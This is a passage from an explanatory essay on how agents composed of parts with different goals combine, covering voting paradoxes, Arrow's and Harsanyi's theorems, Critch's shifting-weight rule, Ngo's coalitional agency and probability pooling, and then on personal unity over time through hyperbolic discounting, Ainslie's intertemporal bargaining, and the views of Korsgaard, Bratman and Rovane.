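An agent's preferences can only be so incomplete. Suppose the mushroom subagent stopped caring about mushrooms and came to dislike pepperoni exactly as much as the other subagent likes it. Every swap that pleased one would hurt the other, so a committee that needed unanimity would accept no swaps. Each subagent would still want something, but the committee would keep whatever pizza it had and would not be trying to get anything.

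## What happens when parts with different goals are combined

Majority voting avoids the vetoes that can paralyse the pizza committee, but its results may not fit together, even when each voter's preferences do.

Suppose the accountant can finish the accounts tonight, go to bed and finish them at five in the morning, or ask the client for another week. She cares about the deadline, about getting the figures right and about sleep. She makes mistakes when she is tired, but in a week she would have forgotten some of the details. If she works until one she can sleep until eight, which is longer than she would get by going to bed now and rising at five. Her three concerns therefore rank the options differently:

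| Concern | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Tonight | Five o'clock | Another week |
| Accuracy | Five o'clock | Another week | Tonight |
| Sleep | Another week | Tonight | Five o'clock |

Each ranking is transitive. But suppose she compares the options in pairs and chooses the one that ranks higher on most of her concerns. Tonight beats five o'clock on deadline and sleep, five o'clock beats another week on deadline and accuracy, and another week beats tonight on accuracy and sleep. Her preferences form a cycle, like the coffee drinker's. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern among voters in 1785.

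The order in which she makes the comparisons then determines what she does. If she first compares tonight with five o'clock, and then compares the winner with another week, she asks for another week. If she first compares five o'clock with another week, and then compares the winner with tonight, she works tonight.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), experimenters had found that people's preferences often run in cycles when they judge each pair of options separately. In 1954 Kenneth May explained these cycles as the result of a vote among criteria. His explanation would undermine the assumption that rational choice is much less of a problem for one person than for a group, which Kavka's *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?* (1991) calls commonplace. But cycles can arise in other ways, as the coffee drinker's does, so a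 cycle is only weak evidence of an internal vote.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better than majority voting. The rule takes each member's ranking of some fixed options and produces a ranking for the group. Arrow wanted it to meet five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings that the members could have.
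- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, perhaps with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if every member strictly prefers x to y, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no member whose strict preferences the group always shares.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how the members rank x against y.

Arrow proved that if there are more than two options, no rule meets all five.

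A mind could most easily do without unrestricted domain, the requirement that a rule handle every possible combination of rankings. A society needs such a rule because it can't know in advance what its citizens will want, but Susan Hurley pointed out that the way a moral value ranks the options can't change as a person's ranking can. Similarly, the accountant's concern for sleep will always favour the option with more sleep, so her rule needs to handle only the combinations of rankings that her concerns can produce. The cycle in the table remains, but she can use a rule that suits her own concerns and would fail for others.

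Majority voting works in some restricted cases. Suppose she only has to decide when to stop work, and her three concerns favour eleven, midnight and two o'clock. For each concern, moving further from its favourite time in either direction is always worse. Midnight then beats every other time by a majority. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when preferences are single-peaked like these and the number of voters is odd, majority voting never produces a cycle and the middle voter's favourite wins.

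Arrow also assumed that the rule would use only rankings, because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. That assumption is more doubtful for the parts of one brain. If some part of the accountant's brain receives two signals and passes on the stronger, it already compares them on one scale. Suppose tonight, five o'clock and another week score 10, 6 and 0 for the deadline, 0, 4 and 3 for accuracy, and 2, 0 and 3 for sleep. These scores fit the rankings in the table, and the totals are 12, 10 and 6, so the cycle disappears. Amartya Sen showed that measuring the strength of each member's preferences doesn't help unless those strengths can be compared between members. Experiments will have to determine whether the signals in a brain can be compared in this way.

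The other conditions are harder to give up. Allan Gibbard studied rules that keep strict preferences transitive but let ties be intransitive. He found that they all give some group of members a collective power to decide and each of its members a veto, so the result is something like the pizza committee. A mind could also have a dictator, though a dictator in Arrow's sense need not be in charge. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man called Zelig always adopts the preferences of whoever sits next to him. On a committee of three he is always in the majority, so he counts as a dictator although he only follows. Similarly, if the story a person tells herself always matched what she did, that would not show that the story controlled her actions.

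### The discursive dilemma

Parts may also have to settle what is true. Consider three judges who must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The conflict can be worse with three premises. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example in which three workers consider whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a safety device. One majority agrees that the danger is serious, another that the device would work, and another that they can bear the loss. Yet all three workers vote against the sacrifice, because each rejects one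 of the premises.

List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majorities. They assume at least two members and at least two independent propositions, along with the conjunction of the two and its negation. They ask for a rule that always gives a group view that is complete (it accepts each proposition or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). No rule can do this and also satisfy three conditions:

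- Universal domain: the rule accepts every combination of individually rational judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which view.
- Systematicity: the rule treats all propositions alike, so that the group's view of each depends only on who accepts it, and in the same way for all of them.

The example of the three judges shows why. "There was a valid contract", "there was a breach" and "the defendant is not liable" have two votes each, so by anonymity and systematicity the court must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept that the defendant is liable, which implies that there was a valid contract, and the court has already rejected that.

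A mind could easily drop systematicity. List and Pettit describe groups that vote on only some propositions and derive the rest. The court would vote on the contract and the breach, and then find the defendant liable whatever the majority thought about liability. Ismael's ship works similarly, since its computer derives the course from the crew's readings.

It is hard to decide which propositions should be settled first. Someone convinced that the defendant isn't liable may reasonably infer that there was no contract. A brain might start from the reports of its senses, but a person who sees a pink elephant does better to start from the belief that no such elephant is there and infer that their senses are wrong.

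A group can also avoid inconsistency by giving up completeness and accepting only what a large enough majority supports. With three questions, requiring more than two-thirds support guarantees consistency. For three judges that means unanimity, so this court would have no view on any of the three questions.

### Adding up utilities

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi found conditions under which parts with different goals do combine into a whole with one utility function. Each part satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so does the composite. They all agree on the probabilities. If every part is indifferent between two lotteries, the composite is too, and if every part prefers one of them, so does the composite. Harsanyi proved that the composite's utility must then be a weighted sum of the parts' utilities:

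U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

apart from a constant that makes no difference to its choices.

To see why, suppose one outcome is worth 1 to Alice and 0 to Bob, a second is worth 0 to Alice and 1 to Bob, and a third is worth 0.5 to each. Alice and Bob are both indifferent between the third outcome and a fair coin toss between the first two, so the composite must be indifferent as well. By the axioms, the composite values the toss halfway between its values for the first two outcomes, so it must value the third outcome halfway between them too. The same reasoning with other odds and outcomes shows that its utility can depend on theirs only through a weighted sum.

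In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) state the result for an agent that acts on behalf of several people. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one person without being worse for another. If the people agree on how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of their utilities, and the weights stay fixed.

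The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Each part's utility scale is arbitrary, so multiplying all of Alice's utilities by ten would require dividing her weight by ten to keep the composite's choices the same. Choosing the weights therefore raises Arrow's question of how to compare two people's utilities again.

### One cake for two

Richard Ngo objects that weighted sums are too inflexible. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in direct proportion to how much they get, and they want to form a single agent. Whoever has the higher weight gets all the cake. If the weights are equal, the agent doesn't care how the cake is divided, so the smallest incentive could make it give everything to one of them. They could toss a coin, but an expected utility maximiser can't prefer a toss to both of its possible results, so the agent would have no reason to insist on the toss. Whoever lost would also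 have a strong reason to break the agreement.

Scott Garrabrant accepts that fairness conflicts with the independence axiom and rejects the axiom. One rule that violates it is Nash bargaining, which in the simplest case maximizes the product of the parts' expected utilities. If Alice gets the cake with probability p and Bob gets it otherwise, the product is p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half, so an agent that follows this rule strictly prefers the fair toss.

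A reader replying to Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* uses the same fact about tosses to show how two agents can fail to form a single agent. Each of two players may choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin. On this model, a player's choice is intentional if some beliefs and some utility function make it uniquely the best. A player who thinks the other will exploit any predictable choice has a good reason to toss. If both toss, the pair can be treated as one chooser who controls both coins. The pair's choice is then not intentional, even though each player's is, because no utility function makes four equally likely results better than getting the best of the four for certain.

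Defenders of Harsanyi have a good answer about the cake. If Alice values cake in proportion to its amount, she should be happy to get more than twice as much half the time and nothing otherwise. Suppose Alice and Bob share 12 dollars a week, and each week a coin flip decides whose cakes cost one dollar each and whose cost two. If they always split the money evenly, each gets six cakes in a cheap week and three in an expensive one, or 4.5 on average. An agent that gives both the same weight spends all the money on whoever has cheap cakes that week, so each averages six.

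Most people don't value cake this way anyway. If each person's utility is the square root of their share, giving Alice the whole cake produces a total of 1, while giving each person half produces √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41. With diminishing returns like these, maximizing the plain sum of utilities means dividing the cake equally.

Ngo agrees that this works in an ideal case but thinks it fails once the parties can deceive each other or break their word. No agent can see another's utility function, so each has a reason to exaggerate. An agent who learns that no more cake is coming has a reason to leave. And a friend of Alice's might offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would draw Bob's money towards her.

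These problems affect how a composite forms and runs, but they don't refute the theorem. How much they matter for a mind depends on what its parts are like. The accountant's tiredness could exaggerate itself to win an argument only if it were something like a strategist. If it is only a signal, adding it to other signals may work well.

### Parts that expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem requires the parts to agree about probabilities. Suppose Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of rain tomorrow and Bob thinks there is a 30% chance. We want their composite to have one probability for rain and a utility function that is a weighted sum of theirs.

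Consider a bet in which only Alice's cake is at stake. She wins one cake if it rains and loses some number of cakes if it doesn't. Since she thinks rain is 90% likely, she should accept if she stands to lose fewer than nine cakes and refuse if she stands to lose more. Bob doesn't care about her cake, so it seems the composite should choose as she would. To make the same choices on all such bets, it must give rain a probability of 90%. But the same reasoning about Bob's cake requires a probability of 30%. The composite can avoid this conflict only by giving one of them no weight.

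Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved in 1979 that if a group combines its members' beliefs by one rule and their goals by another, it can't in general respect every unanimous preference unless one member decides everything. In 1995 Philippe Mongin reached a similar conclusion without assuming that the group combines beliefs and goals separately. He showed that when members differ enough in both, a group that satisfies the axioms of Savage's theorem can't respect their unanimous preferences unless one member decides everything.

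Respecting unanimity may be a mistake here. Suppose Bob will give Alice a cake if it rains, and she will give him one if it doesn't. Alice puts the chance of rain at 0.9, so she expects to gain 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 cakes. Bob puts it at 0.3, so he expects to gain 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Both want the bet, though it can't produce any cake. Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious because it depends on their different beliefs about the weather.

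If Alice and Bob disagree because each has seen a different forecast, they should compare forecasts before they bet. A mind with something like Ismael's shared map could do this routinely. But if Alice and Bob have the same evidence and started from different assumptions, sharing information may not resolve their disagreement.

### Influence that follows prediction

Andrew Critch took the other course, keeping unanimity and giving up fixed weights. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two people with different beliefs and goals who build a machine to act for both of them. Critch derives a rule, linking each step to the next, that any Pareto-optimal policy for the machine must follow.

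Before anything happens, such a policy maximises a weighted sum of what each person expects to get, where each person's expectation uses that person's own probabilities. Alice's expectation counts what happens after rain at 0.9 of its value to her, and Bob's counts it at 0.3. So once it has rained, the policy acts as though it had multiplied each weight by the probability that its owner gave to rain:

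new weight of i = wᵢPᵢ(e) / [w₁P₁(e) + w₂P₂(e)]

where e is the event that occurred. If the weights start out equal, then after rain

Alice: (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

Bob: (0.5 × 0.3) / 0.60 = 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.25.

If the day is dry instead, Alice's weight falls to 0.125 and Bob's rises to 0.875.

Both want this arrangement in advance. Suppose the machine will have one cake to give out tomorrow, and they value cake in proportion to its amount. With an even split, each expects half a cake. With shifting weights, Alice gets all of it after rain and Bob gets all of it after a dry day, so she expects 0.9 of a cake and he expects 0.7. Each trades influence in a future they consider unlikely for influence in one they consider likely.

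The arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule, with people in place of hypotheses. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple program of this kind and studied how it behaved as each person's weight changed depending on how well that person's beliefs fit the observations.

This bears on whether a good composite needs a stable utility function. After rain, the machine favours Alice's goals three to one, and after a dry day it favours Bob's seven to one. No single set of weights on their utilities fits both cases, yet by Alice's and Bob's own standards, no other policy would be better for one of them without being worse for the other. Someone could restore a single utility function by treating a cake after rain and a cake after a dry day as different outcomes, as with the coffee drinker's cups, but neither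 Alice nor Bob cares about that difference.

The arrangement also has a drawback, because Bob loses influence when he is wrong about the weather even though his goals are no less important. If one part of a mind cares about safety but predicts badly, an efficient deal among the parts could leave the whole mind caring very little about safety.

### Markets, auctions and votes

In 2025 Ngo proposed a theory of "coalitional agency", in which an agent consists of subagents, each a cluster of beliefs and goals that roughly fit together. These subagents compete and cooperate, and may have subagents of their own. Ngo aims to find ways of combining subagents that remain stable when each acts in its own interest.

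Ngo suggests combining subagents' beliefs through a prediction market. Subagents buy shares in claims they consider underpriced and sell those they consider overpriced, so a subagent that spots an inconsistency can profit by correcting it. Such a market can reproduce Critch's weights. Suppose Alice and Bob each have half of the money, and each stakes all of it in proportion to their beliefs. Alice puts 0.45 on rain and 0.05 against, and Bob puts 0.15 on rain and 0.35 against. If it rains, they split the whole pot in proportion to their stakes on rain, so Alice ends up with 0.75 of the money and Bob with 0.25. Ngo takes Critch's result as evidence that subagents would tend to settle on something like a market.

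Choosing actions requires a different arrangement from making predictions. A forecaster can profit by predicting one detail of a plan, but whoever carries out the plan has to control all of it. Ngo proposes that subagents bid for that control, with the winner collecting whatever reward the plan earns. A subagent that expects a reward of 0.6 has no reason to bid 0.8, so it has less to gain from exaggerating the plan's value.

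Values, unlike predictions, never turn out right or wrong, so a market can't settle bets on them. To combine values, Ngo favours a vote, following a proposal by Toby Newberry and Toby Ord for moral decisions. The composite draws a ballot at random and carries out the option marked on it. Because the choice is random, Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, and voters have a reason to compromise. Suppose two equal factions each value their own favourite at 1, the other's at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. Each expects 0.5 if both vote for their favourites, but gets 0.7 if both vote for the compromise. However, a faction may start from an extreme position to win larger concessions.

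Without the compromise, a random ballot is the random dictator rule, and Jørgensen and colleagues found that simulated countries using that rule were hard to predict as single agents. So whether the coalition counts as one agent depends heavily on the bargaining before the vote. Ngo calls the theory vague and tentative, and has only conjectured that bargaining subagents would arrive at these three institutions. If they did, the market's prices would serve as the composite's beliefs and the vote results as its goals.

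Critics ask why subagents capable of bargaining wouldn't merge into one expected utility maximiser. If a deal isn't Pareto-optimal, another deal would make at least one subagent better off and none worse off, and if the subagents share the same beliefs, the Pareto-optimal deals maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo replies that subagents can't foresee every decision they will face, so they do better to agree on a procedure that leaves each of them some control. Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, offer some independent support for expecting conflict to last. They analysed decision-making structures mathematically and found that the best brain possible under natural physiological limits may contain conflicting agents.

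### Probability distributions as agents

Kulveit wants a theory in which a composite is the same type of mathematical object as its parts, so that it can itself be part of a larger composite. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract would not qualify, because a contract is not the same type of object as an agent. Lee and colleagues meet this requirement by treating each agent as a probability distribution and combining several distributions into a new one.

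They consider two ways to do it. Let Pᵢ(o) be the probability that agent i gives to outcome o, and let the weights βᵢ add up to 1. The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities:

P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o).

The logarithmic pool multiplies them instead:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the results add up to 1. In the main theorems an agent's utility for an outcome is log Pᵢ(o), the natural logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. The logarithmic pool then amounts to adding up weighted utilities, as Harsanyi did, and turning the sums back into probabilities.

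An agent's welfare gap is the difference that joining the pool makes to its expected utility:

Δᵢ = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ].

The first term is the agent's average score if outcomes follow the pool, and the second is its average score if they follow its own distribution. If the gap is positive for every agent, they all gain by combining.

Suppose two parts of the accountant both strongly favour finishing by midnight, but one would otherwise work until three and the other would otherwise go straight to bed. With equal weights, the pools are as follows:

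| Outcome | Part A | Part B | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish by midnight | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.953 |
| Work until three | 0.299 | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.024 |
| Bed now | 0.001 | 0.299 | 0.15 | 0.024 |

The logarithmic pool starts with the square root of each product. For midnight this is √(0.7 × 0.7) = 0.7, and for each of the others it is √(0.299 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0173. Dividing each square root by the sum of all three, about 0.7346, gives the last column.

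On its own, Part A has an expected score of

0.7 log 0.7 + 0.299 log 0.299 + 0.001 log 0.001 ≈ −0.618.

Under the logarithmic pool, each part's score rises to about −0.531. Both gain because their shared favourite becomes much more likely, which outweighs the somewhat higher chance of the outcome each most disfavours. Under the linear pool, each part's score falls to about −1.467, because the outcome it gave a probability of 0.001 now has a probability of 0.15.

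Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool can never make some agents better off without making others worse off. They compare it to choosing a dictator at random. The logarithmic pool has the same limitation when there are only two outcomes and two agents with different distributions. Suppose the agents give the first outcome probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. The pool's probability always falls between the two, in this case at about 0.71. This makes the agent at 0.6 better off and the agent at 0.8 worse off, because the second agent wanted the outcome to be more likely. If the agents favour opposite outcomes, both are worse off.

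With three or more outcomes, all the agents can gain, as the accountant's parts do, but for some sets of agents, no choice of weights lets every agent gain. If one agent in the pool is itself a composite, it may gain while one of its subagents loses.

It is less clear that these distributions should be called agents. A forecaster can give a storm a 90% chance without wanting it to happen. Lee and colleagues draw on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent's goals are predictions that it acts to make true. They also point out that training a language model raises the probability it gives to the text it learns from. But this training rewards the model for matching the text, which is no reason to think that the model wants the world to contain more of the text it finds likely.

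The utilities also fit the behaviour badly. If Part A maximised its expected score, it would always choose to finish by midnight and score log 0.7, or about −0.357, which is better than it does alone or in the pool. Part A gains from pooling only because it was already choosing partly at random.

A single distribution also leaves out much of what makes a system an agent in the ordinary sense. Lee and colleagues begin with separate beliefs and goals, but once utility is the logarithm of probability, an agent must prefer whatever outcome it considers more likely. Alice, for example, couldn't expect rain and hope for sunshine. Their analysis also covers one moment at a time, so a distribution by itself doesn't show how the agent would respond to new information.

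The biggest reason for caution is the paper's own theorem that any distribution giving every outcome some chance is the logarithmic pool of any number of different "subagents". A fair coin, for example, is the equal-weight pool of a distribution that gives heads 0.8 and another that gives heads 0.2, and also of a pair that gives heads 0.9 and 0.1. Neither pair is evidence that the coin contains a part that wants heads and a part that wants tails.

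Lee and colleagues accept that the components need not correspond to any identifiable part of a trained network. Their mathematics works well for calculating how tendencies combine once you have reason to think those tendencies exist. To show that one of them is a subagent, you would need to find something in the brain or the network that uses information to pursue a goal of its own.

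## How an agent stays one agent when its preferences change

Critch's machine starts to favour Alice or Bob once it observes the weather, but people's preferences can change even when they learn nothing new. At noon the accountant would rather spend the evening working on the accounts than watching television. At eight she would rather watch television, though she has learned nothing new about either option since noon. No single utility function fits both preferences, yet nearly everyone would say that one person has changed her mind. If that is right, something other than a stable utility function makes her the same agent at noon and at eight.

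### Why preferences reverse

The psychiatrist George Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, traces many such reversals to the way people and animals discount the future, meaning how much less they value a reward because they have to wait for it. The formula is

value now = amount / (1 + k × delay)

where k measures impatience. The curve is a hyperbola, hence the name hyperbolic discounting. Suppose k is 1 per day, and the accountant can have 50 dollars now or 100 dollars in three days:

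50 now: 50 / (1 + 0) = 50

100 in three days: 100 / (1 + 3) = 25

She takes the 50. Now move both payments ten days further off:

50 in ten days: 50 / (1 + 10) ≈ 4.5

100 in thirteen days: 100 / (1 + 13) ≈ 7.1

This time she prefers the 100, but she will switch later if she still can. Two days before the smaller payment, both payments are worth about 16.7 to her, and after that she prefers the 50.

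Economists usually assume exponential discounting, in which each day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. The extra three days then always reduce the larger payment's value by the same proportion, so her preference between the two payments never changes.

A trader could run a money pump on the hyperbolic accountant. Suppose she is due 50 dollars in ten days. For a small fee, the trader replaces this with 100 dollars in thirteen days. Ten days later, for another small fee, the trader exchanges the 100 dollars for 50 on the spot. She now has the 50 she would have had anyway, less two fees. If she foresees the second swap, she can refuse the first or pay to make it irreversible. Ainslie describes animals and people who limit their own later choices. Pigeons will peck a key just to avoid a later choice in which they would be impatient, and shoppers buy tempting goods in small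 packages even when bulk is much cheaper.

Many economists prefer David Laibson's model, in which a reward gets extra weight only when it is imminent. But Ainslie cites people whose preferences often changed with delay even though no payment was imminent. They preferred 50 dollars in one year to 100 in three, but often did not prefer 50 dollars in four years to 100 in six.

A more serious objection is that such choices may not reveal preferences at all. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2025) reports nearly the same hyperbolic pattern in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay. The pattern was stronger in people who chose inconsistently or felt unsure, and it grew when the experimenters made the problems more complex. Some of the apparent impatience may therefore be error in working out what a delayed payment is worth. This finding concerns money and is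 harder to apply to a drinker who knows exactly what the next glass will do. *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards* (Ainslie, 2024) still calls hyperbolic discounting a robust finding, but also mentions another possible cause of reversals, a burst of appetite that people fail to anticipate. People do abandon their plans and later regret it, whichever explanation is right.

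### Bargaining with later selves

Suppose the accountant gets the same offer every week and has to choose a day before the smaller payment. The 50 is then worth 50/2 = 25 and the 100 is worth 100/5 = 20, so she takes the 50. But if she had to choose for four weeks at once, the totals would be

four payments of 50: 25 + 5.6 + 3.1 + 2.2 = 35.9

four payments of 100: 20 + 8.3 + 5.3 + 3.8 = 37.4

and she would take the hundreds. A hyperbolic curve falls steeply at first and slowly later on, so the distant hundreds keep enough value to outweigh this week's temptation. With exponential discounting, choosing in bulk would change nothing, because the 50 would be ahead by the same proportion every week.

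Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested whether students would be more patient if they chose for several occasions at once. They found a smaller, earlier payment that each student slightly preferred to a larger, later one, and then offered the pair five times, several days apart. Many more students took the larger payments when they had to choose for all five occasions at the start. The same happened with slices of pizza. Ainslie and Jon Monterosso found that rats, too, were more patient when one choice determined their sugar water for three trials.

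Outside the laboratory, the accountant can take the 50 this week and resolve to take the 100 from next week on. The table shows what each combination is worth to her now.

| | Takes the 100 in the next three weeks | Takes the 50 in the next three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the 100 this week | 37.4 | 30.9 |
| Takes the 50 this week | 42.4 | 35.9 |

Whatever she does later, taking the 50 this week is worth 5 more. Next week she will face the same kind of choice and reason the same way, so she will end up with 35.9 when she could have had 37.4. This resembles a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, but all of them would do better if they all cooperated. The players here are the accountant at different times, or her "successive selves".

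On Ainslie's account, a personal rule changes the payoffs. Suppose she treats this week's choice as a test case and expects to repeat it every week. Her choice is then only between the 35.9 and the 37.4, so she takes the 100. The extra motivation comes from the later rewards she now believes are at stake, so she needs no separate faculty of willpower.

The rule is vulnerable because she can still get the 42.4 by persuading herself that this week is an exception. Ainslie thinks this is why rules with a bright line last longer. In the figures he cites, most smokers and about half of alcoholics quit for good, but only 5% of overweight dieters keep the weight off. Smokers can stop completely, whereas dieters have to eat something and can always argue about how much. Other differences between food and tobacco might explain these figures equally well. The rats aren't evidence for personal rules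 either, since they presumably didn't treat one choice as a test case for the next.

In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017), the philosopher Michael Bratman objects to the idea of a bargain between selves at different times, because Monday's self will be gone by Friday and can't respond if Friday's self breaks the deal. Ainslie's model doesn't require a response from the earlier self; a recovering alcoholic refuses a single drink because taking it would destroy her confidence that she will stay sober, and without that confidence she has little reason to stay sober tonight.

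In Ainslie's model, today's self must remember what earlier selves did, predict what later ones will do and care about the rewards they will get. Two strangers who used the same desk on alternate days would not treat each other's lapses as evidence about themselves. The model therefore starts with something already close to being one agent. It explains how that agent can become more consistent, but not why it is one agent. Ainslie (2012) accepts in *The Subjective Experience of Intertemporal Bargaining* that we experience ourselves as basically unitary.

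### One body and one life

Christine Korsgaard (1989), in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, argues that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent even if Derek Parfit is right about personal identity. Parfit had argued that a person's existence consists in a brain, a body and a series of related events, with no deeper fact that makes someone the same person from one year to the next.

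One reason is that a person has only one body to act with. If two parts of the accountant's brain sent her limbs conflicting orders, neither order would be carried out. The other reason is what deliberating is like. When she chooses between bed and the accounts, she looks for a reason to act on one wish rather than waiting to see which is stronger, and in doing so she thinks of herself as something over and above both. Korsgaard allows that the strongest wish may in fact win.

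This covers only a single moment, so one body could still house a series of short-lived agents. Korsgaard replies that most of what people care about takes time. Someone who begins a career or a friendship relies on the person who will continue it. For Korsgaard, someone is one person because she leads one life, which reverses the usual view. Korsgaard compares a person to a state. A nation, which is a people with a common history and territory, becomes a state by adopting ways to settle conflicts and plan together, but the state is not an extra entity beyond its citizens.

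The argument depends on a need to act as one, and it isn't obvious who has that need. Pomona College's *Korsgaard's Kantian view of personal identity* (1999), a set of course notes, raises a similar worry, that conclusions reached from the practical point of view presuppose some theoretical ones. The accountant's wishes would each have a reason to make a deal so that the body could move if they were small agents, but not if they are only signals. Evolution could explain how a body comes to settle on one movement at a time without assuming that an agent arranged it, because animals whose limbs received conflicting signals would rarely have lived long enough to breed, but this doesn't explain why anyone should stick to a career.

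Requiring deliberation would also exclude most animals. Korsgaard describes a predator stalking its prey, which knows in a practical sense what it is doing but doesn't observe itself doing it. The predator has one body and must use it for one thing at a time, but it probably doesn't ask itself which of its desires gives it a reason to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that beings incapable of intentional action seem capable of genuine agency. It is therefore better to treat deliberation as a mark of one demanding kind of agent, and to count the predator as an agent because it settles on a course of action to pursue its goals.

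Korsgaard thinks agents need not correspond one-to-one with bodies. Groups can act as units, so agents can differ in size. Thomas Nagel imagined a society that copies each person into new matter once a year after the age of thirty. Such a series of bodies could carry out plans and keep up friendships, and Korsgaard would count it as one person.

### Plans that tie choices together

Bratman examines how someone like the accountant can govern what she does from noon to eight. Once she plans at noon to work tonight, that question is settled, so she can turn to smaller ones, such as where the receipts are, and decline invitations that would get in the way. Her intentions also refer to one another. At noon she intends her later intention to lead her to work tonight, and tonight she intends to follow through on what she decided at noon. Bratman compares this to several people acting together, especially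 the generations who build a cathedral, because earlier builders can influence later ones but later builders can't influence earlier ones. The comparison is only partial, since Bratman holds that a single agent acts throughout.

Plans are especially useful when preferences don't settle what to do. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man who must either stay with his mother or join the Free French, and who cannot rank the two. Suppose he decides to stay and later decides to fight. Each decision expresses something he values, so he may govern himself well at each moment. But if he keeps switching, he will neither look after his mother nor fight. A plan to stay keeps his choices consistent over time without requiring him to rank the options. In this respect it resembles Thornley's policy of remembering rejected options.

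Temptation is harder, because the person does have a preference when it is time to act. In Bratman's example, you resolve in the morning to have only one drink at tonight's party. You know that at the party you will think it better to drink more, and that you will regret it afterwards if you do. Keeping the resolution therefore means acting against your judgement at the time. Bratman suggests that you may also care about governing your own life over time, and that this concern can lead you to judge at the party that it is better to stop at one, though it won't always be strong enough.

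In a review of Bratman's essay collection *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, Elijah Millgram doubts that many people have this aim. He argues that the popularity of romance novels and thrillers suggests many people long to be swept away by uncontrollable passions or urgent events. People also have children, which makes planning much harder. Millgram adds that soldiers who carry out other people's plans need to be just as consistent as people who make their own, so a concern for self-government can't fully explain why consistency matters.

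Stable plans may not be enough for full agency either. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, describes an unwilling addict who plans and has stable intentions, but denies that this stability makes the agency attributable to the addict. This notion of agency is stricter than the loose one, on which someone who uses what he knows to get a drug is plainly an agent.

These objections are weaker if Bratman's theory is about self-government. As Millgram reports, Bratman allows that there can be agents who don't plan, so the theory doesn't exclude animals. It doesn't exclude weak-willed people either, since someone who has a fourth drink after resolving to have only one is still the one drinking, even though she governs herself less well over time.

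### Agents that do not match bodies

Carol Rovane (1997) argues in *The Bounds of Agency* that an agent exists wherever there is a commitment to overall rational unity. Someone with this commitment tries to resolve contradictions among her beliefs, accept what follows from them and rank her preferences. She may often fail, but she counts each failure as a reason to criticise herself. Rovane concludes that several human beings could form one person and that one human being could contain several persons.

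Rovane gives the example of a philosophy department that has to design a degree. If the professors merely vote, they can't explain the requirements to a student. If they pool all their views on the degree and work out what those views support, the department has reasons of its own. Each professor's thoughts about the degree then belong to the department's point of view, while her thoughts about her marriage or her garden belong to another agent, which includes slightly less than the whole human being.

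Korsgaard would point out that each professor has only one body. Rovane replies that using one body requires coordinated movement, which animals manage without any commitment to reasoning consistently. That is a fair reply about walking to the meeting. But suppose the meeting runs late and the professor's daughter is waiting to be picked up. The professor can't both stay and go, so her reasons as a department member and as a mother have to bear on the same decision. This is some evidence that there is an agent of ordinary human size after all.

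It is also doubtful whether any human being has ever housed several persons. Rovane (2006), in *Why do individuals matter?*, mentions Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde, and real dissociative disorders in which patients may show several centres of unity, but acknowledges that one might say these possibilities have never been fully realised. Rovane's book *The Bounds of Agency* relied partly on patients with what was then called multiple personality disorder, some of whom reported that one personality was aware of another's thought. Tim Bayne (2000), in a review of the book, suggests that they may have meant only that they hadn't produced the thought. If Jane lifts your arm, you can deny that you raised it without denying that it is yours. Bayne also knows of no one who claims to be aware of someone else's sensations, such as pain. So several persons in one body may be possible, but these reports don't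 show that it has happened.

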